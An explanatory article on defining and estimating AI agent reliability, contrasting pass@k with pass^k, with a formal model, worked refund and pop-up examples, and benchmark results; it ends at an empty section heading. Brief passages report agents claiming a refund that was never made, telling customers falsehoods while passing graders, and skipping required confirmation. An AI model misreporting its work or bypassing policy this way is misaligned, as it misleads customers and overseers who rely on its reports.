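# Success on one run and success on every run: defining and estimating the reliability of AI agents

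## Why one success does not show that an agent is reliable

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as looking up a record, running code or sending a message, and choosing each action based on the result of the last. An agent's reliability usually means how consistently it completes the same task when run repeatedly. An agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the task, the instructions or the model, whereas an ordinary program that sorts a list correctly today will sort the same list correctly tomorrow. People who test agents therefore distinguish the chance that a single attempt succeeds from the chance that every one of several attempts succeeds, which can be much lower.

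### A refund, from request to grade

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to return a water bottle for a refund, and an AI agent handles the request. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold. The harness passes the customer's message to the model, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and feeds the results back in. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses "an agent" to mean the model and the harness together, which is sensible because a change to either can change the results. To process the return, the agent confirms who the customer is, finds the order, reads the shop's return policy, asks for confirmation and records the return in the shop's database.

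To test this agent, an engineer needs a task, which consists of a starting situation and an instruction. Here, the starting situation is the database before the conversation, and the instruction is the request to return the bottle. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the reset of the database to the final grade. (The literature also calls this a trial, execution or rollout.) The grader marks the finished run as a success or a failure. For a refund test of this kind, Anthropic sketches a grader with several parts. Code checks that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the amount stayed under a limit. A second language model scores the tone of the conversation.

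The evaluation checks the database because an agent's final message is weak evidence that it completed the task. An agent can write that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic judged the result better for the customer than the expected answer. A reported success rate therefore measures how often a particular grader passes the agent.

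### Why the second run can end differently

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The refund agent might therefore start one run by asking for the order number and another by searching for the customer by email address. Because the model computes each new token from all the text before it, a small early difference can grow.

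Most models have a setting called temperature that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, repeated runs of the same task can differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues, in which scores at temperature zero still varied from one repeat to the next. In one pair of runs, the agent had to add a method to Django, a popular web framework. The model generated the same 93 tokens both times. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run went straight to a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and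 passed.

The remaining randomness at temperature zero comes largely from the machines that serve the model. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. A server groups requests from many customers into batches, and the batch size can alter that order. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying load, and the varying batch size it causes, as the primary reason hosted models give different outputs to identical requests. Customers can do little about this. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings, and note that the provider could still change the build, load or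 routing behind a model's name at any time.

Other causes lie outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, delays and ambiguous task descriptions among the sources of variation. In the refund case, the customer is another source, since two people with the same complaint will word it differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, separates random variation during a run from vagueness in the instruction and from changes in the agent's strategy. If the agent is given only the vague instruction to "resolve the complaint" and the grader accepts only a refund to the original card, a run that ends in store credit fails, although store credit was a reasonable reading of the instruction.

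An agent's score on the same task can vary widely from one run to the next. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in office software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

### Chance, averages and independence

Nobody can predict how a given run will end, so it makes sense to treat the result as random, like the toss of a weighted coin. You learn little from one toss, but over very many tosses the share of heads settles near a fixed value. Similarly, an agent's success probability on a task is the share of runs that succeed over very many repeats. An agent with a success probability of 0.7 will succeed on roughly 700 runs out of 1,000, but in any ten runs it may well succeed five times, or nine.

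This is why a single success shows so little. An agent that succeeds three times in ten will get through a one-off demonstration three times in ten, and a person who watched only that demonstration could not tell it apart from an agent that never fails. The one thing a success strictly rules out is that the agent always fails. (A single failure is just as weak as evidence that the agent is useless.)

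Two events are independent if learning how one turned out gives no information about the other. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance of getting two sixes in two rolls of a die is 1/6 × 1/6. Runs of an agent are close to independent when each begins from a clean reset and nothing carries over. If the first run has already refunded the bottle and nobody restores the database, the second run starts from a different state and may fail for that reason alone.

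Take an agent with a success probability of 0.7 on the refund task, and give it three independent runs. There are four possible totals.

| Successes in three runs | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 44.1% |
| 1 | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 18.9% |
| 0 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |

The chance of at least one success in three runs is the sum of every row except the bottom one, 97.3%. The chance of three successes is the top row, 34.3%. A company could advertise the agent with the 97% figure and a critic could dismiss it with the 34% figure, and both figures would be correct. The 63-point difference is the chance that some runs succeed and others fail. The difference grows with more runs. Over ten runs, at least one success is almost certain, while the chance of ten successes is under 3%.

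### Where the two measures came from

The less strict measure, the chance of at least one success in k runs, comes from research on programs that write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ code and tried candidate programs one by one against test cases. They reported the share of problems solved within a set number of trials. The system solved about a quarter of the problems when it could submit only its top candidate, and 44.7% with 100 trials.

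Two years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard under the name pass@k. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and tested it on 164 small programming problems, each with a handful of unit tests (short automatic checks of what the code does). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 70.2% of them. On one of the harder problems, a single sample had a success probability of 0.005, but 100 independent samples would include at least one working program about 39% of the time.

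This way of counting makes sense for code because a wrong candidate uses only computing time, and the tests reject it before the programmer sees it. But it depends on having those tests. As Chen and colleagues made clear, pass@k describes the best of k samples when the choice is made with prior knowledge of the tests. In their experiments, a further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the unit tests selected from 100 samples. When the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about seven points over one sample, compared with roughly 40 when the tests made the selection.

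Many agent tasks have no such filter. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the money has gone out before anyone can compare that attempt with a better one. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, criticizes the metric using a twenty-sided die. If "success" means rolling one particular face, the die succeeds on 5% of rolls but scores 99.4% at k = 100. Brooker makes an exception for cases where tasks are simple, checking is dependable and no person is waiting on each attempt. That exception seems right, and it covers code generation with good tests.

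Customer service needs agents that succeed repeatedly, and the stricter measure started there. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks from the company Sierra, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. At k = 1 it is identical to pass@1, the average success rate. A customer who gets one attempt has reason to care only about that figure, but larger values of k matter to the business because it will meet the same request many times and wants every customer served correctly.

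In one task printed in the conference version of the paper (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a second language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent succeeds if the only change in the final database is the bottle's return, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if the agent's messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64. The team revised the customers' instructions until each allowed only one correct final database, so that repeating a task would vary the wording of the conversation without changing the correct result. They concede that an agent could still pass if it broke the shop's policy by issuing the return without first asking for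 confirmation.

GPT-4o, among the best models available in 2024, completed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks and about 35% of the 50 airline tasks on a single run. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. This means that if eight customers made the same request, chosen at random from the retail tasks, at least one of them would get the wrong result about three times in four.

Those scores are now out of date. Some of the airline failures were probably not the agent's fault, since Princeton's *Benchmark* page for those tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults in the grading or the task description, including wrong answer keys. Agents have also improved a great deal. In *Mingbird* (2026), an agent built on a small open model passed all 114 tasks in the telecom section of τ²-bench, the successor test. But there is still a gap between the two measures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report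 that a desktop agent running on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, and in all ten runs on about 36%.

The perfect telecom score came from one run per task. It is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how many of the 114 tasks the agent would pass again, or pass eight times in a row. Calling an agent reliable is a prediction about future runs. How many successes does it predict, on which tasks, and with what held fixed between runs, and what evidence would support it?

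## The formal model: a task, a policy and two probabilities

To predict how an agent will do on future runs, you have to specify what stays the same between runs and what may vary. Researchers usually do this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting step by step in an environment whose full state the agent cannot see. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

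### States, actions and the task

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a short version of the model for agents that operate a desktop computer. It has six parts, ⟨S, O, A, T, I, R⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | On a desktop |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | files, settings, open windows |
| O | the possible observations | screenshots |
| A | the possible actions | clicks, typed text |
| T | the transition function: for each state and action, the probability of every next state | a click usually opens the page, but sometimes the page fails to load |
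| I | the possible instructions | "Make Times New Roman the default Font" |
| R | the reward function: a score from 0 to 1 for a whole trajectory | a check of the saved settings |

A task is a starting situation s_0 and an instruction I, written as the pair x = (s_0, I). A trajectory, y, is the record of one run: s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on to the final state.

Under this definition, changing either the instruction or the initial state creates a different task. One of the desktop instructions asked the agent to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. A rewritten version named the file, the six columns and the figures to use, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. In the model these are two different tasks, each with its own success probability. The team also ran agents on desktops with a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon set and time zone.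 These changes alter s_0 and therefore x, so they also create a different task, although most people would call it the same one.

The transition function captures the environment's own randomness. *OSWorld* (2024), the benchmark that supplied these desktop tasks, used a simpler function that gives exactly one next state for each state and action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced that single state with probabilities over possible next states. A survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), gives the example of a command to turn off the lights, which works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them on because of a network delay or a system error.

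### What a fuller model settles

The six-part model leaves some questions open, such as how a state produces a screenshot and when a run has to stop. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) answers them while describing Thinkingbox, a test with 507 simulated business workflows such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Its model of a task has eight parts, (S, A, O, P, Z, R, μ, H). Z, μ and H are new, P is the transition function T under another letter, and the instruction now reaches the agent through a simulated user.

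Z is the observation kernel, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's choices can depend only on the history h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, o_t), which is everything it has observed and done up to step t. The policy π(a_t | h_t) gives the probability of each action after each history. The refund agent from the previous section cannot act on the customer's order record until a lookup adds it to the history, even though the record was in the database from the start. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the history itself as the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with no hidden state.

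As in τ-bench, the simulated user is a language model playing the customer. It opens with the same message in every run, then answers the agent's questions from a short list of facts. For one membership upgrade, the list contains a name, an email address and the customer's reason for upgrading. Only the agent can call tools, so Li and colleagues treat the customer as part of the environment, like the database. The success probability therefore describes an agent facing this particular customer, and replacing the model that plays the customer changes the task. In τ²-bench the customer can use tools too, and the formal model is a decentralized POMDP with two players who take turns. Success there depends on both players' policies. To define a success probability for the agent alone, an evaluator has to fix the customer's policy and treat it as part of the environment.

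Even with a fixed policy, the customer may behave differently towards different agents. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 customer messages for claims supported by neither the customer's facts nor the conversation. The check flagged 6.3% of messages overall, but 0.4% in conversations with one Qwen model and 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed about half of a sample of the flags, so the true rates are probably lower. If the differences are real, though, some agents' success probabilities are affected by a customer who invents things more often.

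The initial-state distribution, μ, gives the probability of each starting state. Thinkingbox resets every attempt at a task to the same state, so μ puts all its probability on that state and adds no information to x = (s_0, I). μ is useful when an evaluator wants the starting state to vary, for example by randomizing the wallpaper and time zone within one task instead of defining separate tasks. Specifying μ also makes clear what a reset has to restore. Two attempts at a Thinkingbox task must not share database rows, stored tool results or side effects.

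The horizon, H, is the maximum number of steps in a run, and it ensures that every run eventually gets a grade. In Thinkingbox the customer sends at most ten follow-up messages, and a run that uses all ten goes through the same checks as any other. The limit can decide whether a run succeeds. The first *OSWorld* experiments allowed 15 steps, so an agent that needed 20 for a task could not complete it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, allows 500 steps.

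A test also needs a rule for runs that end in an error. Li and colleagues count an error from the model provider's server as a failed run. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test with 555 tasks on customer records, excludes infrastructure failures but counts those the model caused, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. On an unreliable server, the same agent would have a lower success probability under the first rule. The first rule is better for estimating how often customers will get their refunds, and the second is better for comparing models, because it leaves out failures the models didn't cause.

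The reward in Thinkingbox is a product of checks. Each check c_i returns 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and the grade for a run is

V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

A single 0 makes the product 0. Banerjee and colleagues, who grade the same way, describe a run in which the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The agent's reply, its tool calls and their order all passed, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. The run's grade was therefore 0, whereas averaging the four checks would have given 0.75.

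Some checks depend on more than the final state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* fails a run if the agent attempts a prohibited action, even when the tool blocks it and no record changes. A reward on whole trajectories, as in the six-part model, can take account of such an attempt. Li and colleagues achieve the same by including a log of events in the state, so that the final state contains the information about earlier steps that the checks require.

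### From a policy to a distribution over trajectories

A policy alone does not determine how a run will go, and neither does an environment. Together they give every possible trajectory a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

Pr(y | x) = μ(s_0) × Z(o_0 | s_0) × π(a_0 | h_0) × T(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × Z(o_1 | s_1, a_0) × π(a_1 | h_1) × …

The environment starts in some state, the agent observes part of it and acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. An action here is a whole message or tool call, so its probability, π(a_t | h_t), combines the probabilities of its tokens.

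Chance can enter in six places.

| Where | Part of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | μ | a random time zone (Thinkingbox has no such variation) |
| Choice of action | π | Thinkingbox samples most agents' tokens at temperature 1.0 |
| Effect of an action | T | the command to turn off the lights fails |
| Observation | Z | a screenshot catches a page before it has finished loading |
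| Simulated user | T and Z | the customer, sampled at temperature 0.3, words a reply differently |
| Grader | R | a language model judges the agent's final message |

Few tests have all six. In τ-bench, as Yao and colleagues describe it, the same database call in the same state always returns the same result, and the randomness comes from the two language models in the conversation, which are enough to make the whole run random. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, also reports that its tools are deterministic but its customer is not.

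Grading in Thinkingbox is almost deterministic. For 477 of the 507 tasks, code compares the final database with the correct one. For the other 30, a language model also judges the agent's final message, at temperature zero, which reduces variation but may not remove it. If a grader sometimes gives the same trajectory different marks, the formal model can assign each trajectory a probability of passing instead of a 1 or 0.

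Much of this randomness comes from outside the agent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) writes the distribution over trajectories as π(y | x) and explains that it includes the randomness of the environment and the user, although the notation shows only the policy. The paper holds fixed the whole configuration under test, meaning the policy, the harness and the environment's set-up. For a fixed configuration, task and grader, the success probability is a single number, though usually unknown.

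### The two probabilities

Let r_j be the grade of run j, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success probability of the agent on task x is

p(x) = E[r_1] = Pr(r_1 = 1)

E is the expected value, the average over very many repeats. The two expressions are equal because the average of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones. You can also find p(x) by summing Pr(y | x) over all trajectories that pass.

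Repeated-run reliability is the probability that all k runs succeed:

R_k(x) = E[r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k] = Pr(r_1 = 1, r_2 = 1, …, r_k = 1)

The product is 1 when every run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that every run succeeds. (R_k is unrelated to the reward function R.) The Thinkingbox grade is constructed the same way, since a run passes only if all m checks pass. With eight runs of a task with five checks, R_8 is the probability that all 40 checks pass.

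Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give both definitions in this form, but they write n for the number of runs in the second. They also use n for the number of times they run each task to estimate the probability. These numbers can differ. For example, an evaluator might run a task 20 times to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row, so k is a clearer letter for the number of successes required.

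Nothing in the second definition says that the runs are independent. It is a joint probability, and it has a value even if the first run affects the second. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also defines reliability as a joint probability, and notes that it equals the single-run probability raised to the power k only under independence. Others include independence in the definition. Yao and colleagues specify independent trials with the same distribution, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) specifies independent episodes. When the k runs are independent and have the same success probability,

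R_k(x) = p(x)^k

The joint definition is the better starting point because independence depends on how someone ran the agent and may not hold.

### Turning a score into a pass or a fail

Both definitions need grades of 0 or 1, but many graders give scores in between. *OSWorld* could award a decimal below 1 for partial achievement. *OSWorld 2.0* scores each task on a set of checkpoints, about 27 on average, because under pass-or-fail grading an agent that missed only a final verification step would get the same zero as one that did nothing. The choice of grading makes a large difference on long tasks. In the June 2026 results for *OSWorld 2.0*, the best set-up, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had an average partial score of 54.8% but fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

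To get a probability of success from such scores, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off and count every run that reaches it as a success. *Beyond pass@1* requires a score of exactly 1.0. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define the reward as a number from 0 to 1 and then consider only binary outcomes "for simplicity". In one of their prompts, which has a language model compare earlier runs, they use the most lenient cut-off possible and count any run that scored above 0 as a success.

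Suppose an agent fills in an expense claim. In 60% of runs it completes everything and scores 1.0. In 30% it forgets an optional note and scores 0.8, in 8% it enters only the date and amount and scores 0.3, and in the remaining 2% it scores 0. The runs are independent.

| A run succeeds if it scores | p | R_8 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.017 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| anything above 0 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

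The agent behaves identically in every row, but moving from the strictest cut-off to the most lenient raises p by a factor of about 1.6 and R_8 by a factor of about 50. So a reliability figure means little without its cut-off, and omitting it is more misleading than it would be for an average success rate.

The cut-off is needed because the average score isn't a probability of success. In this example the average is 0.864, and raising it to the eighth power gives 0.31, which is the expected product of eight scores and not the probability of any event. Two runs that each score 0.8 multiply that product by 0.64, whether or not anyone would accept either claim.

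If the user needs every checkpoint to be met, the natural cut-off is a score of exactly 1.0, because a refund of the right amount to the wrong card is still a failure. A lower cut-off makes sense if some checkpoints are optional, as with the note on the expense claim, but it would be cleaner to remove those from the grade and require the rest.

Adding or removing checks has the same effect as moving the cut-off. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, on the tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents did nothing prohibited in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%. Either figure could be reported as a success rate. Checks can also be missing. Most Thinkingbox tasks are graded on the database alone, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may still pass if it makes the right change and then tells the customer something false about it.

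### A pop-up that appears in one run in five

For example, an agent has to submit a form on a website, with the same initial state and instruction in every run. When the agent opens the page, a pop-up covers the form with probability 0.2. The agent always succeeds if there is no pop-up, but if one appears, it closes the pop-up and finishes the form 75% of the time, and otherwise clicks the wrong button and loses the form. The grader checks whether the website has received the form.

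The 0.2 belongs to the transition function and the 0.75 to the policy. There are three kinds of trajectory.

| Trajectory | Calculation | Probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pop-up, form submitted | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Pop-up closed, form submitted | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Pop-up, wrong button | 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

Adding the two successful rows gives p = 0.95. Now let the agent do the task eight times, with a fresh and independent chance of a pop-up each time. The probability that all eight runs succeed is

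R_8 = 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

An agent that fails one time in twenty therefore has about one chance in three of failing at least once in eight runs. Over fourteen runs, it is more likely than not to fail at least once.

You can check the result by counting pop-ups. If j of the eight runs have a pop-up, all eight succeed with probability 0.75^j.

| Pop-ups in eight runs | Probability of that many | Chance that all eight runs succeed | Product |
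|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | 1 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.75 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.563 | 0.165 |
| 3 or more | 0.203 | 0.388 on average | 0.079 |

The last column adds up to 0.66 again, allowing for rounding. The agent meets at least one pop-up in about five out of six sets of eight runs, so its weakness with pop-ups matters far more over eight runs than in one.

Neither p nor R_8 shows where the failures come from. An agent that never met a pop-up but chose the wrong menu in 5% of runs would have the same two values. To improve the agent, its developers also need the trajectories. If they taught it to handle 95% of pop-ups instead of 75%, p would rise from 0.95 to 0.99 and R_8 from 0.66 to 0.92.

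The calculation of R_8 also depends on a fresh draw in each run. If a single draw determined whether the pop-up appeared in all eight runs, p for a single run would still be 0.95, but R_8 would no longer be 0.95^8.

### When nothing is left to chance

If nothing is random, the initial state is fixed, the policy always picks the same action after the same history, each action has one possible effect and one possible observation, the customer always gives the same reply to the same message, and the grader always gives the same trajectory the same mark. Only one trajectory is then possible, and it either passes or fails, so p is 1 or 0 and every run gets the same grade. R_k therefore equals p for every k, and a single run is enough to establish both, as it would be for an ordinary sorting program.

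Removing only the agent's randomness doesn't guarantee that the chance of success on every run equals the chance of success on one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, but all three models they tested were still less likely to succeed three times in a row than on a single run.

Determinism also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent that makes the same mistake in every run has p = 0 and R_k = 0. The two probabilities can be equal even if the agent isn't deterministic. It might ask its questions in a different order each time, or look up the customer before the order in one run and after it in the next, but p and R_k are both 1 if every trajectory that can occur passes the checks.

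## How success on one run relates to success on all runs

When runs of the same task are independent, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs is R_k = p^k, where p is its probability of success on one run. Each additional run multiplies this probability by p, so it keeps falling as k grows unless p is 0 or 1.

### One task, many runs

| p | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
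|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% |

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has about one chance in eight of succeeding twenty times in a row. If an agent has a high success probability and fails on average once in N runs, it will succeed N times in a row about 37% of the time. For instance, an agent with a success probability of 0.99 gets through 100 runs without a failure with probability 0.366.

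Often the practical question runs the other way. A company decides how reliable the agent has to be over k runs and wants to know what success probability that requires. Taking the k-th root of both sides gives

p = R_k^(1/k)

For 90% reliability over 20 runs, p must be 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.9947. That allows roughly one failure in 190 runs.

| Required R_k | p for 5 runs | p for 20 runs | p for 100 runs |
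|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.871 | 0.966 | 0.9931 |
| 90% | 0.979 | 0.9947 | 0.9989 |
| 99% | 0.9980 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |

When the target R_k for success on all k runs is high, the maximum allowable failure rate per run is close to (1 − R_k)/k. For a target of 90% over 20 runs, this gives 0.1/20 = 0.005, while the exact value is 0.0053. Doubling the number of runs therefore cuts the allowable failure rate by about half, and raising the target from 90% to 99% cuts it by about a factor of ten.

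### Does R_k add anything to p?

R_k is arguably redundant, because it is calculated from p alone. For a fixed k, p^k always rises with p, so either can be calculated from the other. If one agent is more likely than another to succeed on a single run of a task, it is also more likely to succeed on all of twenty runs. Milletarì and Kundu observe that the true success probability determines the distribution of a single pass-or-fail outcome. They also call single-attempt success a central measure of practical performance, since users want a task done without having to ask again.

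For one task with independent runs, the sceptic is right, and R_k offers only a better scale. Success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but the chances of succeeding on all 50 of 50 runs are 61% and 95%. Brooker calls people who use agents "exponentially unforgiving", because their work has several steps and they are happy only when all of them succeed. A plain failure rate would also show the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, though, as one failure in 100 runs versus one in 1,000.

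The objection fails when an evaluator averages over tasks with different success probabilities. Two agents can then have the same average success rate on one run but very different average rates of succeeding on all five runs.

### The task mix

The task mix is the distribution of an agent's success probability, p(x), when the task x is drawn at random from a set. Milletarì and Kundu construct it formally as the pushforward of the task distribution under p. In their example, an evaluator selects one task 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The evaluator selects a second task the other 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. The task mix therefore puts a weight of 0.75 on the value 0.2 and a weight of 0.25 on the value 0.8.

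The mix depends on the agent as much as on the tasks. Another agent might find the rarer task harder. Replacing the model, rewriting the instructions or adding easy tasks can change the mix.

pass^k is the average of p(x)^k over the task mix. In this example,

pass^1 = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

pass^5 = 0.75 × 0.2^5 + 0.25 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.082

The correct calculation raises each task's success rate to the fifth power and then averages the results. Raising the average success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.35^5 ≈ 0.005, which is too low by a factor of about 16.

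The smaller number is still the probability of something, namely that five tasks picked independently all succeed, with one run each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability in this way. They start from the standard definition in software engineering, the probability of operating without failure for a specified time in a specified environment, and replace the time with a number of future tasks. Each task is an independent draw from an "operational profile", the distribution of tasks that users actually bring. The probability of n successes is then the n-th power of the average, so pass^1 is all you need to calculate it. (They restrict the definition to tasks that start in a fresh session, and exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next.)

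The two calculations can give very different results. GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% on the τ-bench retail tasks is its chance of correctly serving eight customers who all make the same request. If each customer's request were chosen separately, that chance would be the eighth power of its pass^1, 0.61^8, or about 2%. A shop with varied customers would greatly overestimate its chance of getting through eight requests without a mistake if it relied on pass^8. pass^k is the right measure when the same task recurs, such as a weekly report or a standard refund.

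### Why pass^k is at least the k-th power of pass^1

In these examples repeating one task was safer than attempting several different ones. This is true for every task mix, and the proof is short. Write m for pass^1, the average of p. For k of 2 or more, the graph of p^k curves upwards between 0 and 1, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

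Now average both sides over the tasks. The average of p − m is zero, because m is the average of p, so the last term disappears:

pass^k ≥ m^k = (pass^1)^k

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight) is at least the function's value at the average. An online textbook page, *6.2.5 Jensen's Inequality*, introduces it through the case k = 2, which holds because the variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, and a variance cannot be negative.

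There is also an upper limit. A number between 0 and 1 never grows when you raise it to a higher power, so p^k ≤ p on every task and

(pass^1)^k ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^1

Where an agent falls between these limits depends on how its successes are spread over the tasks. Consider three agents with a pass^1 of 0.70. If p is 0.7 on every task, pass^5 is at the lower limit, 0.17. If p is 1 on 70% of the tasks and 0 on the others, pass^5 is at the upper limit, 0.70. If p is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half, pass^5 is 0.31.

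Real agents have tended to lie nearer the upper limit. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three desktop agents three times on each task:

| Model | pass^1 | (pass^1)^3 | Measured pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

For all three models, the rate of success on all three runs was closer to pass^1 than to its cube. The obvious explanation is that some tasks were easy for each agent and others close to impossible, although dependence between runs of the same task could account for part of the gap. The gap can be much larger over more runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on Thinkingbox, and the twentieth power of that is about 0.03%, but Li and colleagues measured a pass^20 of 47.5%.

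### When two agents change places

Suppose agent A succeeds with probability 0.8 on each task. Agent B succeeds with probability 1 on 70% of the tasks and with probability 0.1 on the other 30%.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Agent B | 0.73 | 0.703 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

A scores seven points higher than B on a single run, but B scores higher when two or more runs must all succeed. When five runs must all succeed, B's score is more than twice A's.

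Both rankings are valid. A is the better choice if each task comes up once, or if someone can check the result and try again. In five runs, A succeeds at least once on 99.97% of tasks, compared with 82% for B. B is better for repeated work, especially if its owner can identify the tasks it handles perfectly and use it only for those, whereas A would not be dependable on any selection of tasks.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, offer a way to see when such a reversal is possible. For any threshold τ between 0 and 1, they calculate the share of tasks on which the success probability is at least τ, written G(τ). For agent A this share is 1 up to a threshold of 0.8 and then drops to 0. For agent B it is 1 up to a threshold of 0.1 and 0.7 from there on. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of G(τ) over all thresholds, with most of the weight on low thresholds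 when k is large. The same argument works for pass^k. Since p^k is the integral of k × τ^(k−1) from 0 to p, averaging over tasks gives

pass^k = ∫ k × τ^(k−1) × G(τ) dτ, from 0 to 1

and here the weight moves towards high thresholds as k grows. At k = 5, thresholds above 0.8 carry 67% of the weight in pass^5 and 0.03% of the weight in pass@5. B beats A at exactly those thresholds, which is why it wins on pass^5 and loses on pass@5.

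Therefore, if one agent's G(τ) is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass^k is at least as high for every k. The agents' ranking by pass^k can reverse as k changes only if their G(τ) curves cross.

In practice, the model with the highest average success rate is not always the one that solves the most problems consistently. Dragoi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on algebra problems using several reinforcement-learning methods, then tested each version on integrals. The version trained with GRPO had the highest average success rate, at 59.7%, compared with 58.6% for the version trained with KL-Cov. But the KL-Cov version solved 56.3% of the problems at least 80% of the time, while the GRPO version did so for only 48.7%. GRPO's one-point lead in average success may well be noise, but KL-Cov's lead of nearly eight points at the 80% threshold is harder to dismiss.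 The result shows that such a reversal can happen, but because the test used mathematics problems with a single answer to check, it doesn't show how common reversals are among agents.

### What the whole curve reveals

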